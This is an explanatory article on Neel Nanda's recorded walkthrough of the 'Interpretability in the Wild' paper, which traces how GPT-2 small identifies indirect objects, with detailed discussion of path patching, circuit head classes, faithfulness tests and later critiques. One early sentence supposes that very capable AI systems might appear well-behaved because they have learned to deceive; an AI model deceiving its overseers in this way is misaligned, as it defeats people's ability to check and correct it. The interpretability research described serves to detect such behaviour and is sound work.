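# Neel Nanda's recorded walkthrough of the "Interpretability in the Wild" paper

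## The recording and the task it discusses

On 7 November 2022 Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, published a two-part video discussion on YouTube titled *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had posted the paper to arXiv six days earlier. *Interpretability in the Wild* explains how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, completes one kind of sentence. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. The authors call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, and they traced most of the model's success at it to 26 of its internal components.

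Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, three of the paper's five authors, joined Nanda for the recording. The other two, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, did not take part. All five did the work at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and Steinhardt also held a post at UC Berkeley. Part 1 of the recording runs 57 minutes and covers the paper's main themes. In Part 2, which runs an hour and 46 minutes, the group reads through the paper and discusses how the circuit works and how the authors found it.

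The walkthrough is about work in mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda compared on the podcast AXRP to taking a compiled program that runs but is hard to read and working back to its source code. Training produces a network with millions of numbers that can do a task competently, but nobody ever wrote down the method it uses, and Nanda wants to recover it. He says he finds the work fun, but he also has a safety reason for doing it. It may be hard to tell whether very capable systems behave well because they are aligned or because they have learned to deceive, and he would like people to be able to check.

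In November 2022 Nanda was doing independent research and producing resources for newcomers. He had worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah on reverse engineering transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and had left by mid-October. He was about to join DeepMind when he recorded the AXRP interview. Wang and colleagues thank him for feedback on the IOI paper, and they used EasyTransformer, his software library for inspecting and altering a model's internal values. They also added functions to it, as they mention in their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*. The recording is therefore a friendly exposition by someone who already thought the work was good, not an independent review. In the announcement, Nanda also urged readers to apply by 13 November to REMIX, a month-long research programme that Redwood Research first ran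 that winter.

Nanda said he made the walkthrough because he wanted to understand the paper better, thought that making one would force him to, and hoped it would help other people as well. He considered the paper a good illustration of how to reverse engineer a real model rigorously, and called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". He did not name the other two, but one was presumably the induction head, a pattern-copying mechanism he had worked on at Anthropic. He told AXRP that his group had found induction heads in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

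The format was still new to Nanda. In October he had filmed *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour monologue in which he read a paper he had co-written and commented on which parts he found confusing, underrated or a waste of time. For the IOI paper, he talked with the authors about work he had not written. He lost his own video to technical problems, so he does not appear on screen. He trimmed the footage himself and asked viewers whether the trimming was worth doing. Two weeks later, in *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, he told other researchers that such videos are far more useful for the effort they take than papers are.

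The IOI recording is now used as teaching material. Nanda links to it as "my interview with the authors" in the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that quickly reworks part of the IOI analysis. The tutorial is for TransformerLens, which EasyTransformer has since become, according to TransformerLens' *Getting Started* page. *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, a study-group guide to the ARENA training course, lists the recording among the material that the course's notebook recommends. Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, teach the IOI paper with a notebook they modelled on Nanda's tutorial.

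This account of the recording is based on Nanda's written announcement and the comments under it, and the technical account on the paper and its companion material.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Common words are usually single tokens, but rarer ones may split into several. Nanda told AXRP that "nappies" takes two. One prompt in his tutorial opens with John and Mary's trip to the store and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". It has 16 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma.

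For the next token, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of token *t* = e^(logit of *t*) / sum of e^(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Only the gaps between logits matter here. Add five to every logit and all the probabilities stay where they were.

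Between the input and the logits lies the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its place in the text. The model has 12 layers, and each makes two additions, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP (multilayer perceptron):

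stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, a step called layer norm, and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can work out how much each component added to the logit for "Mary". The rescaling makes this slightly inexact, but it works well enough that researchers usually start with it.

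The MLP processes each position separately, so at the final "to" it can't directly access the vector at "Mary". Attention heads move the name to that position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in total. Researchers label them by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

At the final "to", an attention head computes a query, which is like a search request, from the vector at that position. It also computes a key and a value from the vector at each position up to and including that one. The key is a sort of label for matching against the query, and the value is the content available for copying. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. When researchers say the head attends to "Mary", they mean only that most of the weight falls on "Mary". The head then averages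 the values using those weights, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "to".

Wang and colleagues combine these operations into two matrices per head. The QK (query-key) matrix determines where the head reads, and the OV (output-value) matrix determines what it writes. The distinction matters because two heads could both attend to "Mary" but write different things, one the name itself and the other only its position in the sentence. Attention patterns are easy to plot, but they are also easy to over-interpret because they show only where a head reads.

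"Interpretability in the Wild" defines a circuit as a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. It identifies one mainly through path patching, which tests one connection at a time, and sorts the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes.

### The task and the model's scores

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the small version has about 124 million parameters. That was already tiny when Nanda made the recording, since GPT-3, released two years earlier, had 175 billion. *Some lessons learned* nevertheless describes the model as a step up, because most earlier end-to-end explanations had covered toy models, which do only the task under study. Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that the approach was not doomed on a real language model with thousands of other behaviours.

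The authors openly said they chose the task because it looked tractable. They call this kind of work "streetlight interpretability" because they looked where the light was good. IOI has a clear right answer and seems to need discrete steps, which makes a tidy circuit more likely, and the authors did not expect it to represent how hard interpretability is in general. A clean result on IOI is therefore weak evidence about messier behaviours.

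In the paper's notation, the indirect object (Mary) is IO and the subject (John) is S. The subject appears first at S1 and again at S2, and the prompt ends with a token called END, here the final "to". The correct continuation is the IO name.

The prompts come from 15 templates, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". The authors filled the slots at random from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of common places and objects. They used only one-token words so that positions line up between prompts. Random filling produces some odd sentences, including one in which Elizabeth decides to give someone a bone at school. Every template has two versions, one naming the subject first (BABA) and the other naming it second (ABBA), so a rule like "repeat the first name" would be right only half the time.

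The templates are a little looser than the paper's description of them. Wang and colleagues describe an opening dependent clause followed by a main clause in which the subject gives the other person an object. Only five of the 15 templates open with a dependent clause, and in two templates one person "said to" the other after a long argument, with no object given. More importantly, in all 15 the indirect object is the only name that has occurred just once. A grammatical rule (find the recipient) and a counting rule (find the name without a duplicate) therefore give the same answer on every prompt, so a high score on this dataset doesn't show which rule a model uses.

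Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the IO name a higher logit than the S name 99.3% of the time. The IO name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, but its mean probability was 49%.

Those last two percentages can look contradictory, as if the model were nearly perfect and also wrong half the time. They measure different contests. The 99.3% comes from a race between two names, while the 49% is the right name's share against the entire vocabulary. Nanda's tutorial has the model's output for the milk prompt above, and the five leading tokens make the point:

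| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.07% |
| the | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| John | 15.35 | 4.54% |
| them | 15.25 | 4.11% |
| his | 14.84 | 2.73% |

"Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John", so its probability would be 94% if those were the only two options. Its actual probability is 70% because "the", "them", "his" and many less likely tokens are also possible. Many of these would be good English (John might have given the milk to his sister), so a probability well below 100% doesn't indicate that the model has mixed up the names.

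This is why the authors relied mainly on the logit difference. Subtracting one name's log probability from the other's cancels the softmax total, which is the same for both, and leaves the difference between their logits. A difference of 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, however much probability goes to pronouns and articles. Nanda makes the same argument in the TransformerLens tutorial, where he explains that the metric controls for everything else the model has to work out, such as whether a name should come next at all, and isolates the choice between the two people. He also runs each sentence in two versions, with each name as the right answer once, because the model is biased towards some names. Its final layer norm alone adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary".

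The logit difference on Nanda's eight test prompts averages 3.55, almost exactly the paper's 3.56, but ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. In the prompt where Sid gives Dan an apple, the right name is not quite six times as probable as the wrong one. With the names swapped, it is nearly 200 times as probable. The authors put the standard deviation at roughly 40% and had no good hypothesis to explain it, though they suspected that the model uses subtly different circuits for different templates and that the one they had found was the most active across the whole set.

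## How the circuit was found and how it works

"Interpretability in the Wild" finds the circuit by working backwards from the logits. It first looks for heads that directly affect the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", then for the heads that those depend on, and so on back towards the names in the sentence. At each step, it uses path patching to identify which heads matter. To work out what a head does, it examines the head's attention pattern and runs further tests.

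### Path patching

Path patching needs two prompts. The original is an ordinary IOI prompt, such as the one about Mary and John. The second keeps the template but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". "Interpretability in the Wild" calls these ABC prompts. No name repeats, so nobody is the obvious recipient, but the grammar is the same and a name is still a plausible next word. Copying a head's output from the ABC prompt into a run on the original removes the head's information about which name is which and keeps most of the rest.

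The researchers learned how much this choice matters from a mistake. In early versions of the work, they switched heads off by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary IOI prompts. Switching off the heads that detect repeated names then had little effect, which made no sense if the model needed them. The averages had removed the information about which name was repeated, but not the fact that some name was repeated. Averages over ABC prompts remove both pieces of information.

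An experiment in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) illustrates the same point on a different task. When researchers corrupted the input to GPT-2's heads 5.6 and 6.1, the model became less likely to continue with a number. Patching in a different number had no effect on those heads, which suggests that they respond to the presence of a number rather than its value. ABC prompts similarly pick out the heads that choose between names, and will mostly miss any that establish that a name should come next.

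The simpler method is activation patching, in which a researcher swaps one head's output and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the answer changes, the head matters. But *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) explains that this result doesn't show whether the head acted on the logits itself or altered a later head that did. Nanda uses activation patching in his TransformerLens tutorial and warns that it identifies a circuit's components without showing how they connect. He adds that he and the *Interpretability in the Wild* authors discuss some of patching's limitations in the recording.

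In path patching, the connection under test runs from a sender head to a receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream. Suppose the sender is head 7.9 and the receiver is the query of head 9.9. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the ABC prompt and record every internal value.
2. Run the original prompt and do the same.
3. Run the original again, with every head frozen at its recorded output except 7.9, which gets its output from the ABC prompt. Save the query that 9.9 would compute under these conditions.
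4. Run the original one last time, replace 9.9's query with the saved one, and let everything after it respond normally.

The drop in logit difference in the fourth run measures how important the connection is. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The third run isolates the direct effect of head 7.9 on head 9.9 by freezing heads 8.6 and 8.10. Those heads also read 7.9's output, so under ordinary activation patching they would change too and could pass the change on to 9.9.

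A "direct" connection between two heads may pass through several MLPs, because "Interpretability in the Wild" recomputed the MLPs in the third run instead of freezing them. Effects after the receiver aren't isolated either. In the fourth run, later heads respond to the altered query, and some may cancel part of its effect.

A more general problem with activation patching is that the result for one component also includes its interactions with others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed this mathematically in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and demonstrated it on the IOI circuit itself, where the method misses some components and makes others look more important than they are. Effect sizes from patching are best read as specific to the prompts used and the state of the other heads.

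### Working back from the output

"Interpretability in the Wild" began with the final residual stream at END as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally favor the correct name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these heads normally work against the correct name.

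Nanda reached similar conclusions in the TransformerLens tutorial with a quicker method, adding up what each component contributes to the two names' logits. Up to layer 7, the model can't do the task at all. Almost all of its performance comes from the attention heads in layer 9, mainly 9.6 and 9.9, and the attention layers after that reduce its performance.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to the IO name with an average probability of 0.59. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and named them name movers. Across 500 samples, they found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the vector at a name just after the first MLP, applied the head's OV matrix as if all its attention were on that name, and converted the result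 to logits. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they make the model less likely to predict the names they attend to. "Interpretability in the Wild" calls them negative name movers. They pass the copying test 98% of the time when the sign of the OV matrix is flipped, compared with 12% for an average head. Nanda calculated that 10.7 alone makes the wrong name seven times more likely. The paper speculates that these heads hedge the model's predictions because training penalises confident mistakes heavily, but it doesn't test this.

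Copying explains how "Mary" gets to the output, but a name mover could just as well copy "John". Nanda's tutorial explains why the choice is hard to make at the final "to". Attention is bad at counting, because a head that puts 0.3 of its attention on each of two Johns produces the same average as one that puts 0.6 on a single John. The problem is much easier at the second "John", where a head only has to find an earlier copy of the current token. The model then has to move the result to the final "to". Nanda saw two natural ways for the model to use it there. It could gather all the names and delete the repeated one, or it could direct attention away from the repeated one in the first place, which is what GPT-2 small does.

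The steering could in principle work through the name movers' queries, keys or values. "Interpretability in the Wild" concentrated on the queries because the values seemed only to supply the name for copying, and the key at "Mary" can't hold much about the task, since nothing at that position can depend on the second "John", which comes later. Path patching to the queries identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which put an average of 0.51 of their attention from END on S2. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from the IO name to S1. The paper calls them S-inhibition heads because they normally keep attention off the subject.

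The next step back was to ask what the S-inhibition heads read at S2. Path patching to their values picked out four heads, which fall into two pairs:

- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1. These are duplicate token heads.
- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token after S1, which is "went" in the Mary and John sentence. These are induction heads.

An induction head normally continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head attends to B and raises B's logit. It finds B using a previous token head, which has already written at B's position that the token before it was A. "Interpretability in the Wild" looked for previous token heads by path patching to the induction heads' keys at the token after S1, and found heads 2.2 and 4.11.

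Nanda found it strange that the circuit includes induction heads. The task depends on whether "John" appeared earlier, not on what followed it, and the model already has duplicate token heads to detect the repetition. His best guess is that training reused existing induction heads because they happen to respond only to repeated tokens. If so, circuits in larger models may be harder to interpret, since more of their parts will have originally formed for other purposes.

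"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested these six heads on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. The two duplicate token heads were among the model's top three heads for attending to a token's earlier copy, the two previous token heads scored highest for attending one token back, and the two induction heads were in the top five for induction. Random tokens have no grammar and no recipients, so this is decent evidence that the labels describe what the heads do generally. The paper cites lack of time for not confirming the duplicate token heads' mechanism in the weights.

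Three other heads in the circuit, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, fit their labels less well. They influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, and the authors called them "fuzzy" versions of the duplicate token and induction heads. Head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the token after S1, and 0.10 doesn't register as a duplicate token head on random tokens.

### The position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, yet they make the name movers avoid S1. They could do this by passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (the second name in the sentence). "Interpretability in the Wild" calls the first a token signal and the second a position signal. Both signals identify the same word on an ordinary prompt, so the researchers built prompts that separate them. They then copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts into runs on the original prompt, this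 time with ordinary activation patching.

Swapping the first two names in the Mary and John sentence gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but his first mention is now where Mary's was, so the token signal is unchanged and the position signal is inverted. If the opening is unchanged but Mary gives the drink, both signals are inverted. If Alice and Peter go to the store and Peter gives the drink, the position signal is unchanged but the repeated name is irrelevant to the original sentence. Combining these changes gives six cases.

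Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum describes the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

S_pos is 1 when the position signal is the original and −1 when it is inverted. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. When both signals are original, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, and the measured value is 3.55.

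| Position signal | Token signal | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Original | Unrelated | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| Original | Inverted | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Inverted | Original | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Inverted | Unrelated | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.30 | −3.16 |

Position has more than twice the weight of the name, so the model follows position when the two conflict. With the right name but the wrong position, the logit difference is −0.99, which means the model prefers "John". With both inverted, the preference for "John" is almost as strong as the normal preference for "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" gives the formula's average error as 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula's, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant would improve the fit. The gap may reflect a slight preference for the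 IO name that doesn't depend on the S-inhibition heads.

The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. "Interpretability in the Wild" patched in those heads' outputs from prompts with altered positions, and the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions produced less than 8% of that fall. The token signal presumably comes from S2 itself, where the S-inhibition heads can read the word "John".

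### The whole circuit

In the Mary and John sentence, the steps run in this order:

1. At "went", the previous token heads (layers 2 and 4) record that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads (mainly in layers 5 and 6) attend to "went", using the record left there. Both write information about where the first "John" was.
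3. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8) attend to the second "John" and bring that information over, along with the name.
4. Also at "to", the name movers (layers 9 and 10) use it in their queries. They attend to "Mary" more than to either "John" and raise the logit of "Mary", while the negative name movers take some of that back.

Nanda's tutorial supports this order. His prompts differed only in the second mention of the subject, and he patched the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patching at that position restored the right answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where patching worked changed to the final "to".

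The full circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which the authors discovered only after switching off the regular ones.

| Class | Heads | Where active | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | Record the preceding token |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Find the earlier copy of the name |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Find the token after the earlier copy |
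| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Copy the IO name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Take over if the name movers are off |

These 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. "Interpretability in the Wild" gives a figure of 1.1% because it counts pairs of a head and a token position, and a 16-token prompt has 2,304 such pairs. Both figures are correct, but 1.1% makes the circuit sound much sparser, and 18% better measures how much of the model's attention machinery the circuit includes.

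The total also varies between versions of the paper. Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads in both their ICLR and NeurIPS conference abstracts. According to the TransformerLens tutorial, a later version added head 9.0 as a backup name mover and removed head 11.3. That swap doesn't change the total, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Changing the model's answer takes far fewer heads than the 26 in the circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of selected heads with their outputs on a different prompt, and measured how often the model then gave the other prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, a set of three heads was enough, but no single head or pair was. These three heads may carry the answer at some point in the computation, but others still have to work it out beforehand and turn it into a name afterwards.

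### What the authors left unexplained

The circuit consists entirely of attention heads, and the MLPs on its paths are black boxes. Wang and colleagues found that switching off the first MLP alone reverses the model's preference between the names. Switching off any one of the later MLPs does little, but switching them all off together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model needs them for something. Nanda suspects that the first MLP matters on almost any task because later layers seem to read its output in place of the original token vectors, though he had only suggestive evidence for this. In Nanda's announcement of the recording, Conmy suggested studying GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that he said does the task by composing MLPs. An account based only on attention heads would miss most of what happens in that model.

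The authors also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Path patching to their queries found no head with a significant effect, and the three fuzzy heads that act on their keys only partly explain the attention. The authors suspected that many components each contribute a little, which is hard to detect by testing one connection at a time.

They also didn't know how the model encodes the position signal. When they patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a sentence with a longer opening, which moves both mentions of the subject by the same amount, the logit difference barely changed (3.57, against 3.56 before). This suggests that the signal is the distance from S2 back to S1 rather than S1's absolute position. But this is a single experiment, and it doesn't show how the heads would compute a distance or how the name movers would use one. Variengien marked the question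 as hard in his list of open problems for Nanda's announcement.

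## How complete the explanation is

Wang and colleagues discovered the eight backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any name movers, since every type of head in the circuit had several copies. They switched off heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. These three heads normally do most of the copying, so the model should have done far worse without them, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

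After turning off the name movers, the authors ran path patching again and found that other late heads had taken over. They kept the eight that changed the logit difference by more than 2% and didn't already belong to another class, a choice they admit was arbitrary. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both people and copy both names, while 11.2 mostly copies the subject, which is the wrong answer. "Interpretability in the Wild" contradicts itself on 9.7, which copies the subject according to the main text but lowers the subject's score according to the appendix. These backup heads explain only part of the recovery. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to increase it.

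A researcher who judged the name movers only by switching them off would conclude that they hardly matter. A circuit without backups could also match the model's normal performance, so good performance doesn't prove that the circuit is complete.

### What switching a head off means

"Interpretability in the Wild" switches off a head by mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but it gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant offset. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set. A name mover's average output, for example, still carries the information that a name is coming, but not which name.

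The early mistake of averaging over ordinary IOI prompts especially undermined the tests of the whole circuit. Those tests fix every head outside the circuit at its average output, so the averages could supply the information that a name was repeated even if no head in the circuit detected it. After switching to ABC prompts, the researchers also averaged within each template separately, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

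### The three tests

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests a circuit *C* by mean-ablating every attention head outside it and leaving the MLPs running. F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference with those heads ablated, and F(M) is the whole model's, which is 3.56.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap for the 26-head circuit is 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. But in the appendix data for the minimality test, the intact circuit scores 2.62, which would be 74%. "Interpretability in the Wild" doesn't explain the difference.

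Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. The authors illustrate it with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one works. Someone who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful explanation but has missed half the mechanism. The way to expose this is to remove that circuit from both the explanation and the model. The explanation now has nothing left, but the model carries on with the other circuit. More generally, for any set *K* of heads in the circuit:

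incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit has a small gap for every possible set of heads *K*. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, far too many to check, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tests a sample. Ten random sets gave small gaps, and so did removing each class of heads in turn. A greedy search, which builds up a set by repeatedly adding the head that looks most damaging from a random handful, found gaps as large as 3.09.

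The worst completeness gap the search found is 87% of the model's logit difference. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, but only by coincidence. It measures the share of performance the circuit keeps, so a higher figure is better, whereas a larger completeness gap is worse.

The greedy result should count for more than the others, because completeness requires a small gap for every set, and the random check covered only ten of 67 million. The sets with large gaps don't show what the explanation is missing. One consists of heads 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, a mixture of name movers, induction heads and a previous token head, and the authors couldn't interpret it.

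Minimality asks whether the circuit contains anything unneeded. For each head *v*, the authors looked for a set *K* of other heads that makes *v*'s contribution visible:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

In the imaginary model, removing one piece of the first circuit changes nothing while the second still works, so *K* has to be the second circuit. In GPT-2 small, every head passed with a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Duplicate token head 0.1 scored highest, at about 37%, while backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely reached 1%.

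This test is fairly easy to pass, since "Interpretability in the Wild" could choose a different *K* for each head. A head can also pass by lowering the circuit's performance, so passing shows that a head has an effect, but not that it helps. For example, once heads 9.9 and 10.0 are off, removing 9.6, a name mover, raises the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also compares its circuit with a naive one containing only 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, and two each of the induction and duplicate token heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, probably because its omissions cancel out. It lacks both the backup name movers, which support the right name, and the negative name movers, which work against it. In the minimality data, removing the two negative name movers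 from the full circuit raises its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, well above the whole model's.

The naive circuit does poorly on the completeness tests. The model loses only 5% of its performance without its name movers, but the naive circuit has no other heads that copy names. Removing random sets of heads also produces large gaps between the naive circuit and the model. The 26-head circuit does well on both tests, but under the greedy search it does about as badly as the naive circuit.

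### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research later developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing, partly because of lessons from the IOI work. A researcher states which paths through the model matter, and the test replaces the values on all the other paths with values from different prompts. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same. Variengien tried this on the IOI circuit and posted the results in a comment under the paper's companion post. His replacement prompts used the same template as the original but a random subject and indirect object.

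| Test | What stayed intact | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, in the paper | The circuit's heads and all MLPs | 87% |
| First scrubbing test | Paths through the circuit's heads, with every MLP along them | 50% |
| Second scrubbing test | Direct connections between the circuit's heads, plus inputs the paper hadn't explained | 22% |

The first scrubbing test matches the paper's claim closely, since the authors had always treated MLPs as black boxes. The second is stricter inside the circuit because it cuts the routes that pass through MLPs between heads. But it is lenient at the edges, where it leaves intact, for instance, everything that feeds the S-inhibition heads' queries, which the authors had never managed to explain. The fall from 50% to 22% despite this leniency suggests that the MLPs between heads matter a good deal.

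Both results are very noisy, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points across prompts. With 100 samples, the averages should still be accurate to within roughly six points. Variengien didn't know where the noise came from but suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model.

He offered two reasons for the drop from 87%. First, values from another prompt do more damage than averages because they can carry the wrong name as well as remove the right one. Second, causal scrubbing restricts which heads can communicate. In the faithfulness test, the name movers at the final "to" could read the induction heads' output directly from the second "John", a shortcut that isn't part of the proposed circuit. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, though not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was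 that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths matter too, and nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

### The reviewers' objections

The paper appeared at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference. The program chairs wrote that the reviewers were mainly concerned about a thin discussion of limitations and some overstated or poorly supported claims, and asked the authors to fix both. One reviewer had noticed that the draft defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". These are quite different claims, because the model gives the right name an average probability of 49%. The authors clarified the definition late in the review process.

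The same reviewer objected to the metric. The faithfulness test averages the logit difference over all prompts first and compares the circuit with the model afterwards, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Two invented prompts are enough to show the problem:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
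| Average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

This circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it is wrong on both prompts. Its average absolute error is 3, which is as large as the model's own score.

Just over a year after publication, a critical review on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the companion post, took up the same objection. The LessWrong reviewer had helped with the replies to the conference reviewers and was impressed by the two critiques from the conference reviewer who raised the objection. According to the review, the IOI circuit does not hold up well when the errors can't cancel, and it is probably overfit to the average. The LessWrong reviewer still considered the average the right choice for this task, because some of a model's behaviour is just noise and an explanation of why it performs well needn't reproduce all of it. This reasoning doesn't apply if the aim is to understand the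 model's mistakes.

The reviewer was also torn about the choice of an easy, algorithmic task. He thought that studying something easy to interpret made sense for such early work, but that it may have drawn attention away from the looser heuristics and memorised patterns that models also use.

Another complaint, which applied to the whole field, was that an explanation can score well and still miss what matters most. Suppose random guessing has a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 10, the model has a loss of 2.1, and the explanation achieves 2.6. The explanation then recovers 93.7% of the model's improvement over random guessing, but a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also achieve 2.6. The missing 6.3% could contain exactly what makes the larger model worth explaining.

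"Interpretability in the Wild" had already conceded much of this. Its introduction admits that the circuit fails the hardest tests, and the companion post describes the three criteria as only partial validation and recommends causal scrubbing instead. When a commenter asked whether the circuit was incomplete, one of the authors agreed that it couldn't explain the full range of the model's outputs, because the team had always averaged over prompts. If Elizabeth gives someone a bone, the recipient could be a dog, while a kiss is more likely to go to a person, and extra components presumably take that into account.

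In LessWrong's annual review, Nanda gave the paper a 9, while the critical reviewer gave it a 4. Nanda called it one of his favourite interpretability papers of 2022. He defended the narrow task, arguing that a model's components do different jobs in different contexts and that a narrow set of prompts lets researchers ignore most of those jobs. He accepted that this is less ambitious than explaining what a component does in every context, but thought it could be enough to debug a particular failure.

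The two reviews disagree less than you would expect from their scores. Most of what Nanda valued doesn't depend on the circuit being complete. He had not expected backup heads or negative heads, and one good example is enough to show that they exist. He also valued path patching and having a concrete circuit to teach with. The critical reviewer valued the paper for several of the same reasons, and added that "Interpretability in the Wild" couldn't have included causal scrubbing at the time because its own results had helped to inspire the method.

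### Later tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the 87% depends on the way the authors measured it. They varied one choice at a time and found that the score moved with nearly all of them:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
- Replacing outputs with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, clearly so when they ablated whole heads.
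- Ablating at every token position, and not just outside the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered it.
- Averaging over more ABC prompts raised it. The original work used only about seven per template, which might help to explain why the intact circuit has two different scores in the paper.

The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model scores 1 and 5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 on both. "Interpretability in the Wild" averages first, which would give the circuit 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 300% and 60%, which average to 180%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher figures on the real data when they took the percentages first.

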